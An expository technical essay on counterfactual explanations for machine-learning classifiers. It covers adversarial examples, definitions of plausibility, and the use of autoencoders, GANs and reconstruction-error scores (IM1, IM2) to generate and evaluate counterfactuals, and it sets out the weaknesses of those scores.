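# Autoencoders and generative adversarial networks as a source of plausible counterfactual explanations, and reconstruction loss as a measure of closeness

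## Counterfactual explanations and what makes one plausible

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one decision of a machine-learning model by presenting a changed version of the input that the model decides differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and is refused a loan. The explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns one fact on which the decision depended, and nobody has to understand the model's internal workings. Similarly, if a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) labels a handwritten digit as a 9, a counterfactual explanation would be a picture in much the same handwriting that it labels as a 7, perhaps with the loop of the 9 opened on the left.

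Counterfactual explanations draw on an idea from philosophy. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, recounts David Lewis's view that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Lewis admitted that closeness between worlds was the weak point of his account. Wachter and colleagues applied the account to decisions by algorithms, so that people could understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. The same weakness remains in machine learning, where someone has to define closeness with a formula.

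### The search for a counterfactual

Let x be the original input, f the classifier, y′ the outcome asked for and x′ the counterfactual. The usual search looks for the x′ that minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

The prediction loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's output on x′ is from y′, and the distance d measures how far x′ is from x. The weight λ sets how much d counts relative to ℓ. Increasing λ keeps x′ closer to x but can leave the classifier's output further from y′.

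Wachter and colleagues themselves attached λ to the prediction loss, the squared difference (f(x′) − y′)², and raised λ step by step until the output came close enough to y′. For any fixed λ, the two versions have the same solutions once λ is replaced with 1/λ, but anyone comparing papers has to check which term λ multiplies. The search uses the same kind of optimiser as neural network training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Since the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

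For tables of personal data they recommended the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between one person's value and the median value. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and number of open loans on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute values, instead of squares, tends to leave most features exactly where they were.

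A cruder distance gave strange results in their test on law-school records. The model predicted a student's first-year grade from an earlier grade average, an entrance-exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1, and the search looked for changes that would bring the prediction to the average. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search returned races of 0.3 and −0.4. After the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them adds little to the distance. When the researchers scaled each feature by its spread, those two grade averages became 3.5 and 2.9. Scaling did not remove the fractional races, which still required the explicit rule. This suggests that rescaling the distance is not enough to keep x′ possible.

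### Why the plain search finds adversarial examples

A grade average of −1.6 is obviously impossible, but when the same search fails on images, people can't see the failure. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) minimised the size of a change to an image plus the classifier's loss on a wrong class. This is nearly the same sum, though nobody had yet proposed it as an explanation. They called the results adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough for the classifier to assign a different class. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the root mean square change per pixel averaged between 0.058 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. By comparison, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise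 made the digits hardly readable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why such small changes do so much when large random ones do so little. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the effects add up and the total shifts by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ε of 0.25 shifts the total by 196 times the average size of a weight. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In their test, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered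 images wrong, although people could still read them easily. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness.

An adversarial change can solve the optimisation problem well. The classifier gives the requested outcome, the distance is tiny, and the objective is about as low as it can get. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues described such a change as "a counterfactual by a different name". They added that a solution has to come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the starting point.

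In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on MNIST and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. Although the network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7, only the method that used a separately trained generative model produced a plausible one. The plain search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and a method that relies on the network's own confidence produced something that looked like an adversarial example.

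A small debate arose around 2020 over whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, called them formally equivalent and argued that they differ in meaning, because a useful counterfactual changes something for which people have a concept. Freiesleben distinguished them by two formal properties. An adversarial example must be misclassified, which depends on the true label and not only on f and d. A counterfactual explanation must be as close to the original as possible, which an adversarial example need not be. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds coincide, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be otherwise. If either the true label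 or a human concept makes the difference, no choice of λ will supply it, and the search needs information about real data from another source.

An alternative is to make the classifier more robust through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In 2014, this cut the error rate of one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used defences. The plain search has to make more meaningful changes to alter a robust classifier's prediction. However, *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that robust classifiers are often significantly less accurate. Retraining also produces a different model, so it doesn't help a bank explain the one it already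 uses.

Robustness may not make a classifier categorize images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image they saw. The four classifiers predicted individual choices with an accuracy of 48.6% to 51.3%, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them with an accuracy of 85.0% to 86.8%. Part of that gap comes from the design, since two classifiers that disagree about an image cannot both match a person's choice. Still, people largely agreed with one another, and no classifier predicted their choices much better than the others did.

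### Four properties, and a fifth that is easily confused with them

Researchers judge a counterfactual by several properties. Validity means that f gives x′ the requested outcome. Like many papers, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) reports validity as the share of people for whom the method succeeds. Proximity is how close x′ is to x under a stated distance. Sparsity is how few features differ. The loan explanation changes one feature, while the adversarial noise of Goodfellow and colleagues changes nearly every pixel. Plausibility is how well x′ fits the distribution of real data, usually the data of the target class. Such adversarial noise does very well on validity and proximity but badly on sparsity and plausibility.

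How a method combines the properties matters as much as which ones it includes. In a weighted sum, a very short distance can make up for a very implausible result. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies four scores, one for each property, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could actually make the change. This depends on the applicant's options, while plausibility depends on the data, so either can hold without the other. Suppose the counterfactual for a 50-year-old applicant changes only their age, to 40. The bank may have lent to many such 40-year-olds, but the applicant cannot get younger. The usual remedy is a rule limiting which features can change, and how. Fair Recourse for All lets users name the features they are willing to change, and *GradCFA* (2026) accepts permitted ranges for each feature, with age allowed to rise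 but not fall. GradCFA treats this rule as part of plausibility, which shows how loosely the literature uses the terms. Actionability hardly matters for a picture of a digit, since no person has to make the change.

### Rival definitions of plausibility

By 2022 there were more than a hundred methods for generating counterfactuals, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports that all of them were claimed to produce plausible results. Some researchers used "plausible" to mean close to the original, others to mean within the data distribution, and others to mean similar to a typical member of the target class, so whether a counterfactual counts as plausible depends on the definition. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) found that very few methods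 prioritize plausibility.

The simplest definition of plausibility requires p(x′) > γ, where p is the probability density of real inputs and γ is a chosen threshold. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, explain that this is too weak because a dense region may contain mostly members of the original class, and an adversarial example can lie among them. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, had already included the target class in the density requirement. They take the x′ closest to x among all those with f(x′) = y′ and p(x′, y′) ≥ γ. Their p is the joint density of input and class, so a given γ is harder to reach for a rare class. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, adopt this definition but use the density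 within the class, which removes that effect.

Artelt and Hammer also showed how to compute such a counterfactual. They fit the target class with a mixture of m bell-shaped (Gaussian) components and approximate the mixture's density by that of its largest component. This approximation never overestimates the density and underestimates it by at most a factor of m. Requiring one component to reach the density floor is a convex quadratic constraint, so x′ must lie inside an ellipsoid around that component's centre. For simple classifiers and suitable distances, standard solvers can then solve the whole problem efficiently. The method solves it once per component and keeps the closest solution.

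Tan and colleagues instead train a network to tell the K real classes from an extra class of uniform random noise. At the optimum, its score for class k minus its score for noise equals log p(x | k) plus a constant, so the network also provides a density estimate. They want this estimate because equally accurate classifiers tend to disagree where data are sparse, and a counterfactual found there may hold for one classifier and fail for another. Raising the density threshold makes classifiers more likely to agree on the counterfactual but moves it farther from the original input, and if the threshold is too high, no acceptable x′ may remain nearby.

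Artelt and Hammer proved that if f makes no mistakes, requiring a minimum density makes the condition f(x′) = y′ redundant, because every point above that minimum already satisfies it. All perfect classifiers then have the same counterfactuals, which one can compute from the data alone. A perfectly plausible explanation may therefore contain little information about the particular classifier. This is a problem of faithfulness, which is how well a counterfactual reflects what the classifier has learned.

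Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility without a threshold: x′ is plausible if it is a draw from the distribution of the target class, x′ ~ p(x | y′). This captures the intuition, but it is hard to apply to a single case because a random draw can be improbable. It works better as a condition on a method, requiring that its results over many inputs be distributed like the target class. This condition conflicts with proximity, because a method that always stops at the nearest acceptable point will concentrate its results on the edge of the class that faces x.

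Altmeyer and colleagues measure plausibility by the average distance from x′ to a sample of real members of the target class. This measure is biased towards central points, whether or not any data lie there. If the members of a class form a ring of radius 1, for example, the empty centre scores as more plausible than a point on the ring, because the centre's average distance to the ring is 1 and the point's is 4/π, or about 1.27.

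Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, proposed nearness to a single real case. They find a₀, the closest real instance to x′ that truly belongs to the target class and that f classifies correctly, and compute

P(x′) = d(x′, a₀) / min d(a₀, xᵢ)

where xᵢ runs over the other correctly classified instances of that class. A value near 1 means that x′ is about as far from its neighbour as that neighbour is from the rest. Their motivating case was a bank customer who learns that credit depends on earning a negative amount of money. On a two-dimensional version of the iris data (measurements of flowers), one method's counterfactual for a flower scored 0.82 and another's scored 12.98. That second method stayed between 0 and 3 for 86.7% of the test flowers and reached about 14 for others, so an average over the whole set would have hidden the failures.

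The score depends on only one neighbour, so it is a weak test near outliers. If a₀ is remote, the denominator is large and almost any point close to it will pass. Laugel and colleagues added a separate test, connectedness, which requires a chain of short steps from x′ to a real member of the class without leaving the region that f assigns to that class. When the classifier was deliberately tuned to create small regions that contained no data, 17.8% of counterfactuals failed this test.

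Their score is a special case of the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Later methods use the general form with more neighbours. *ACE* (2025), a sampling method, discards every candidate beyond a fixed cut-off. GradCFA uses a simpler measure, the average distance to the k nearest observed instances of any class.

A counterfactual can be plausible among data of all classes but implausible within its target class, as an example in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows. A model values a house at less than £500,000, and the owner wants to know what would raise the value above that. Increasing only the number of bedrooms in the search is enough to raise the prediction past £500,000. The result is valid, close and as sparse as possible. Because only one number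 has changed, the house is still fairly ordinary among all houses, so it can pass p(x′) > γ, and by GradCFA's measure it has many near neighbours among the cheaper houses. Among houses worth more than £500,000 it is odd, because its floor area is still that of a cheaper house.

All the definitions that refer to the target class identify the odd house as implausible. The density within the class is low there, and a method that kept producing such houses would not match the distribution of expensive ones. For the score of Laugel and colleagues, suppose that only floor area counts. If the nearest expensive house is 60 square metres larger and differs from its own nearest neighbour by 10 square metres, the score is 60/10 = 6. But if the distance gave floor area little weight, this score would also fail to identify the odd house.

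The stricter definitions require the floor area to grow along with the number of bedrooms, so more features change and x′ moves further from x. Van Looveren and Klaise also found this trade-off between sparsity and fit to the target class in their experiments. The example also shows that plausibility differs from actionability. The owner could put up partition walls within a month and get the implausible house, while the plausible one needs an extension.

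### The data manifold and the models that learn it

Returning a real case from the target class guarantees a plausible counterfactual. The earliest methods did this, but as Delaney and colleagues note, they depend on the data set containing a case close enough to x, and often it does not. Generating a synthetic counterfactual requires some description of what real data look like, and a mixture of a few ellipsoids describes images poorly.

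An MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Filling the pixels at random produces static and practically never a digit. Real digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness or loop size, and as any of these varies smoothly, the point traces a curved path through the space. Researchers therefore assume that real data lie on or near a thin, curved region of input space called the data manifold. If the manifold is perfectly thin, an ordinary density is no use as a measure, because it is zero everywhere off the manifold and infinite on it, so the manifold has to be described in some other way.

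A common but contested view is that adversarial examples lie slightly off the manifold, where the classifier has seen no data. Freiesleben lists several rival accounts, including the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues and a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, moving a counterfactual back towards what people find natural may remove part of what the classifier relies on.

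An autoencoder learns the manifold by compression. It consists of an encoder E, which turns an input into a short code z = E(x), and a decoder G, which turns the code back into an input. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average over the training data of

‖x − G(E(x))‖²

With a code of, say, 20 numbers for 784 pixels, the encoder E and decoder G cannot copy arbitrary images and have to use their capacity to represent the ways digits commonly vary. The space of codes is the latent space, and the set of all images the decoder can produce is the learned manifold, which stands in for the real one. AE(x) denotes G(E(x)), the autoencoder's reproduction of x.

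Nothing in this objective governs codes that no training input has. A point halfway between two codes may decode into a digit or into a smudge. A variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this by having the encoder output a small cloud instead of a point: for each coordinate of the code, a mean μ and a spread σ. Training draws z at random from the cloud and minimises, on average,

‖x − G(z)‖² + β · Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

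where the sum runs over the coordinates of the code and β balances the two terms. The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the cloud is from a standard normal distribution, and it is zero exactly when μ = 0 and σ = 1. It draws the clouds together around the origin and keeps them wide enough to overlap, so that there are few gaps and a random z from the normal distribution usually decodes into something like real data. The overlap has a price. Where several inputs share a code, the output with the smallest squared error is their average, and an average of sharp images is a blurred one.

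A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids comparing an output with any particular input. The generator G turns a random code z into an input, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an input is real. The two train against each other on

min_G max_D  𝔼ₓ[log D(x)] + 𝔼_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real data and the second over random codes. Training alternates between them. A step for D raises the sum by scoring real inputs near 1 and generated ones near 0, and a step for G lowers it by moving the generated inputs towards whatever D takes for real. A blurred image is easy to spot as generated, so this training pushes towards sharp ones. It is also prone to instability, and a standard GAN has no encoder, so anyone who wants to edit a particular x first has to find a code for it. Oueslati and colleagues give blurriness in VAEs and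 unstable training in GANs as the reasons why diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since become the standard for counterfactual images.

A generative model can enter the search for a counterfactual in three roles. As a penalty, it leaves x′ free to move anywhere in input space and adds a cost for straying from the data. Van Looveren and Klaise, following earlier work by Dhurandhar and colleagues, add the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and minimise something like

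ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′) + α · ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

with α as the weight of the new term.

When the generative model serves as the search space, x′ must be something its decoder G can produce. The search finds the code z that minimises ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ · d(x, G(z)), and the counterfactual is x′ = G(z). The method that generated the convincing 7 for Altmeyer and colleagues works this way.

A generative model can be trained to turn an input directly into its counterfactual, so no search is needed when someone asks for an explanation. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a GAN of this type, and Sevellec and colleagues' CounterFlow uses a single trained network to change an image from its own class to any other.

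## Reconstruction error as a measure of distance from the data

The penalty ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to indicate how far a counterfactual x′ is from the data. It relies on the autoencoder reconstructing inputs poorly when they differ from its training data. Training lowers the error only on real inputs, so a network trained only on handwritten digits should reconstruct a face poorly, and likewise a 9 with added noise.

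Geometry partly supports using reconstruction error as a measure of distance from the data. AE(x′) is an output of the decoder, so it always lies on the learned manifold. The reconstruction error is the straight-line distance from x′ to AE(x′), so it can't be smaller than the distance from x′ to the nearest point of the manifold. A low error therefore guarantees that x′ is close to something the decoder can produce, but not that any real data lie nearby.

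### The Contrastive Explanations Method

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the penalty in its Contrastive Explanations Method, which borrows the idea of a "pertinent negative" from medicine. If a patient has a cough and a fever, a doctor diagnoses flu rather than pneumonia partly because there are no chills or sputum. For an image, a pertinent negative is the smallest addition that would change the class. In one example, the classifier would label a 3 as a 5 if the digit had a short horizontal line at the top. The digit with the line added is a counterfactual x′ = x + δ, where δ may add ink but not remove it.

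The search minimises

c · ℓ(x′) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

The prediction loss ℓ(x′) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, with a minimum of −κ. It is positive as long as the original class leads. Once another class leads by κ, widening that lead does not lower the loss further. The search has no target class, so it moves towards whichever class is easiest to reach. The weight c starts at 0.1. If 1,000 steps fail to change the class, the next round multiplies c by ten.

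The terms β‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖², the sum of the absolute changes weighted by β and the sum of their squares, together form an elastic net. To handle the absolute values, the optimiser sets any pixel change of size β or less to zero at each step and shrinks the rest by β. With β at 0.1 and pixel values spanning a range of one unit, this already discourages the faint noise typical of adversarial examples. The last term is the autoencoder penalty, whose weight γ Dhurandhar and colleagues set to 100 when they used the penalty and to 0 when they did not.

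The search finds many candidates that change the class, and the method returns the one with the smallest elastic net value, which measures the size of the change. The autoencoder therefore influences which candidates the search finds, but the method doesn't use it to choose among them.

On MNIST, Dhurandhar and colleagues compared explanations generated with and without the autoencoder by eye, and found those without it already quite convincing. With it, the strokes became thicker and more complete, such as the line that closes the top of a 4 to make a 9. Both versions always changed the class. Their autoencoder compressed each image only from 784 numbers to 196, and a code that large can also represent much that isn't a digit.

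Dhurandhar and colleagues left the autoencoder out for their other two data sets. The brain scans came from 293 people, 147 of them diagnosed with autism, and each scan was a 200 × 200 table of correlations between brain regions. That is far too few examples to learn what such tables normally look like. The procurement data had millions of invoices, enough to train an autoencoder, but the features were mostly warning signs, such as a supplier with only a PO box or one registered in a tax haven, and the researchers judged that any combination of allowed values was reasonable. If every combination can occur, there is no thin manifold for an autoencoder to keep the search near. Experts who reviewed a sample of 45 invoices accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, although no autoencoder had guided the search.

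The penalty can also be used during training, as in *DA-DGCEx* (Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti, 2021), which adds it to the loss of a network that outputs counterfactuals directly.

### Prototypes for the target class

An autoencoder trained on all ten digits gives a low reconstruction error to any image that resembles a digit, including the original. A low error therefore doesn't show that a counterfactual resembles its target class, and a density threshold that ignores class has the same limitation. Van Looveren and Klaise show an example in which the search with the penalty turned a 5 into a supposed 3, but the autoencoder reconstructed the result as a clear 5.

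Their remedy uses the encoder. The method labels a sample of training images with the classifier's own predictions and encodes them. For each class, it averages the codes of the K images closest to E(x), and this average is the prototype of the class. It then picks the nearest prototype p of any class other than the original and adds

θ‖E(x′) − p‖²

to the objective. The reconstruction penalty only tells the search that it has gone somewhere bad, while this term gives it somewhere to go. For small tables of data, where an encoder may not be available, the method uses a real case from the other class as the prototype and measures the distance in input space.

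A prototype can replace the prediction loss. If the classifier is a black box, the search has to estimate the gradient of that loss by nudging each pixel up and down, which takes 1,568 calls to the classifier per step for an MNIST image. With a prototype in place of the loss, the search needs only one call per step, to check whether the class has changed. The classifier then affects the result only through that check and the labels it gives the sample.

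To compare the variants, Van Looveren and Klaise defined two scores, for which lower is better. Let AE_y be an autoencoder trained only on the original class, AE_y′ one trained only on the counterfactual's class, and AE one trained on all classes. Then

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_y′(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_y(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_y′(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. IM1 falls below 1 when the network for the new class copies x′ better than the network for the old class does. IM2 is low when the network for the new class and the general network produce nearly the same copy. The unconvincing 3 scored 1.81 on IM1 and 0.15 on IM2, and a more convincing 6, made from a 5 with the help of a prototype, scored 1.04 and 0.12.

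The experiment used 50 test digits from each class and three random seeds for each search, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals per objective. All six objectives included the elastic net.

| Other terms in the objective | Mean IM1 | Mean IM2 | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 1.56 | 0.165 | 13.1 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder penalty | 1.36 | 0.160 | 8.4 |
| Prediction loss, prototype | 1.16 | 0.109 | 3.1 |
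| Prediction loss, autoencoder penalty, prototype | 1.21 | 0.126 | 2.3 |
| Prototype | 1.10 | 0.110 | 1.9 |
| Autoencoder penalty, prototype | 1.19 | 0.127 | 4.0 |

The autoencoder penalty improved only modestly on the plain search and hardly changed IM2. Prototypes did much better. Adding the penalty to a search that already used a prototype made both scores worse, with or without the prediction loss. This counts against the penalty, because IM1 and IM2 are computed from reconstructions and should, if anything, favor it. All six means for IM1 were above 1, which suggests that even the better counterfactuals were often still closer to the original class, as measured by these networks.

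The same study also used a statistical test that compares two sets of images directly, without autoencoders. The test often rejected the hypothesis that counterfactuals made without prototypes followed the distribution of their new class. On a table of breast cancer measurements, using real cases as prototypes lowered mean IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. The table lists the mean and the worst value of features such as cell nucleus radius, and searches with prototypes tended to change these related values together, as one would expect of real tumours.

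### Choosing among edits

Gradient-based searches don't work directly on tree-based models, which often perform best on tabular data but have no gradients to follow. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) uses the reconstruction error without gradients. Its algorithm finds the nearest real case to x that belongs to the other class and is correctly classified. It then copies feature values from this neighbour into x, one at a time, until the prediction changes. In the worst case it copies every value and returns the neighbour itself, so it always finds a counterfactual.

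The order of copying depends on what the user wants. For plausibility, the algorithm picks the edit with the highest reward, where

reward = (gain in score towards the other class) × (fall in reconstruction error)

This product ranks edits oddly when the error rises, which Brughmans and colleagues expect to be common, since a mixture of two real cases is not a real case. Suppose one edit improves the score by 0.5, another improves it by 0.1, and both raise the error by 0.1. Their rewards are −0.05 and −0.01, so the less useful edit ranks higher. An edit that moves the score the wrong way and raises the error ranks above both because its reward is positive.

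The method still did reasonably well. Brughmans and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 40 data sets with two classifiers, a neural network and a random forest, producing 160,000 explanations in total. They ranked the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 on each case and gave the worst rank to any that found no counterfactual. For the neural network, the plausibility version had an average rank of 3.27 on reconstruction error, compared with 4.07 for the version that aims at sparsity and 3.10 for returning the unedited neighbour. The unedited neighbour also ranked better than the plausibility version on IM1, IM2 and average distance to the five nearest training cases, a measure that no version optimises (1.92 against 2.76).

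They also tested whether counterfactuals for the neural network still worked on the random forest. This was true of 94.3% of the unedited neighbours, 81.3% of the counterfactuals from the plausibility version and 68.3% of those from the sparsity version. This is decent evidence that the plausibility version produces more reliable counterfactuals than the sparsity version. It is weaker evidence for the reconstruction error itself, because the plausibility version also copies more features and so ends up closer to a real case regardless of the autoencoder's contribution.

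### The scores in current use

Reconstruction error is still widely used outside work on counterfactuals. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) lists industrial inspection, medical imaging and intrusion detection among the fields that use it to flag unusual inputs. Work on counterfactuals also still uses IM1. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses it to compare the paper's method with two others on five data sets.

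Their method scored best on IM1 in most of these comparisons, and on a separate implausibility score in all of them. For one type of classifier on the breast cancer data, however, the two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders. The new method had the worst IM1, at 1.55 against 1.20 and 1.12, and the best implausibility score, at 5.8 against 7.2 and 7.4. Duell and Fan intend both scores to reflect how well a counterfactual fits the data, so at least one of the scores must be misleading here.

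The field has no agreed way to settle such conflicts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. It's therefore natural for researchers to report the same score as the previous paper.

### How the scores behave on good and bad counterfactuals

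Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested the scores used to evaluate counterfactuals. They generated counterfactuals with three methods that produce visibly different results: a plain gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method, and their own earlier method, which uses an invertible neural network (one that can run backwards from a code to an image) as both classifier and generator. The invertible network's images looked the most realistic, and the prototype method's images mostly looked no better than those from the plain search. The comparison between methods isn't quite fair, since the invertible network's counterfactuals explain its own classifications, while the other two methods explain those of a conventional classifier. This matters less for testing scores, because a good score should still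 separate realistic images from unrealistic ones.

The first test used FakeMNIST, an artificial data set with a known right answer. Its makers shuffled the MNIST digits, gave them random labels, and marked each label in a row of ten pixels in the top left corner. The digit itself is irrelevant, so a good counterfactual changes the corner and leaves the digit alone. The invertible network did this almost perfectly. It had the best IM1 score, 0.68, against 1.03 for the prototype method and 1.22 for the plain search, and it also ranked first on IM2. But FakeMNIST is an easy test of these scores, because the right change is tiny. The invertible network also made the smallest changes of the three, so a score that only rewarded small changes would have ranked it first too.

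On ordinary MNIST, IM2 gave a better score to an almost completely black image than to a readable 8. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that a black image is easy to reproduce because it contains so little. They found more generally that darkening an image lowers its IM2, so a method could improve its score by erasing the digit. Dividing by the image's norm was supposed to make images comparable, but it can't correct this problem on the usual pixel scale, which runs from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. On that scale, an all-black image has a norm of 784 × 0.5 = 392, the largest possible.

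The choice of scale also changes the scores. Take an image with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones. If pixels run from 0 to 1, ‖x′‖₁ is 100, and if they run from −0.5 to 0.5, it is 392. The squared difference between two reconstructions doesn't change when both shift by the same amount, so IM2 differs by a factor of almost four for the same picture. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescored the same counterfactuals on the scale from 0 to 1, with newly trained networks, IM2 rose by factors of 3.7 to 8.6:

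| Method | IM1, −0.5 to 0.5 | IM1, 0 to 1 | 100 × IM2, −0.5 to 0.5 | 100 × IM2, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 2.46 |
| Prototypes | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Invertible network | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 1.47 |

The invertible network scores better than the prototype method on either scale. But anyone who took the prototype method's 0.53 from a paper using one scale and the invertible network's 1.47 from a paper using the other would conclude the opposite. Hvilshøj and colleagues found two published papers whose scales differ in this way and whose IM2 values differ by about a factor of ten.

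Reported values also differ for reasons other than scale. On MNIST, Van Looveren and Klaise reported a mean IM2 of between 0.109 and 0.127 for their prototype method, depending on the variant, while Hvilshøj and colleagues measured 0.0053 for it on what they describe as the same scale. Each group trained its own autoencoders, and no standard set exists. IM1 values also vary between papers. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) reports an IM1 of 2.81 for the prototype method on the breast cancer data, while the original paper reported values around 0.9. Schut, Key and colleagues dropped IM2 because it failed to pick out images from outside the data.

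The hardest test used CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, where the task was to add or remove makeup. The three methods again produced results of very different quality, but their IM1 scores were nearly the same, at 0.98 for the plain search, 0.99 for the prototype method and 1.03 for the invertible network. Both IM1 and IM2 wrongly ranked the plain search first and the invertible network last.

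Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score as a safeguard. It is the share of counterfactuals to which a second classifier, the oracle, assigns the same class as f. The reasoning is that adversarial noise tends to be specific to one model, while a real change should change the output of any competent classifier. On the faces, the oracle's class matched f's for 89.9% of the invertible network's counterfactuals, 82.8% of the plain search's and 32.8% of the prototype method's. The invertible network ranks first, as it should, but 82.8% is high for changes that look adversarial. Some adversarial noise transfers between models, and an oracle similar in design to f will share some of its weaknesses. On MNIST, the plain search's oracle score fell from 73.4% to 48.3% when only the pixel scale and the networks trained for it changed.

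For data with several labels per image, they also proposed the Label Variation Score, which uses a separate classifier for each label and measures how much each one's prediction changes between x and x′. Adding makeup should change the prediction for "lipstick" and leave the one for "smiling" about the same. On the face images, the invertible network's changes followed this pattern. The prototype method's changes affected every label less, as one would expect of noise aimed at a single model.

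### Why small changes pass

Hvilshøj and colleagues suspected that tiny changes get good scores because they add almost no error, even when the autoencoder fails to reproduce them. A short derivation supports this. Write x′ = x + δ and compare what the autoencoder fails to reproduce before and after the change:

[x′ − AE(x′)] − [x − AE(x)] = δ − [AE(x′) − AE(x)]

Let L be the autoencoder's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can move per unit of movement in its input. The bracket on the right then has length at most L‖δ‖, so by the triangle inequality

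| ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖ − ‖x − AE(x)‖ | ≤ (1 + L)‖δ‖

The reconstruction errors of x and x′ differ by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. An adversarial search minimizes ‖δ‖, so unless L is large, the adversarial example's error is close to that of the original real image, which is usually low.

The favourable case for the penalty is an autoencoder that filters out noise completely, so that AE(x′) = AE(x). If δ is also orthogonal to the residual x − AE(x), the squared error rises by exactly ‖δ‖². Suppose the network reconstructs real digits with a typical error of 0.1 per pixel. Noise of 0.058 per pixel, the smallest average that Szegedy and colleagues reported, raises this to √(0.1² + 0.058²), or about 0.116. The error could easily differ by more than this between a neat digit and an untidy one.

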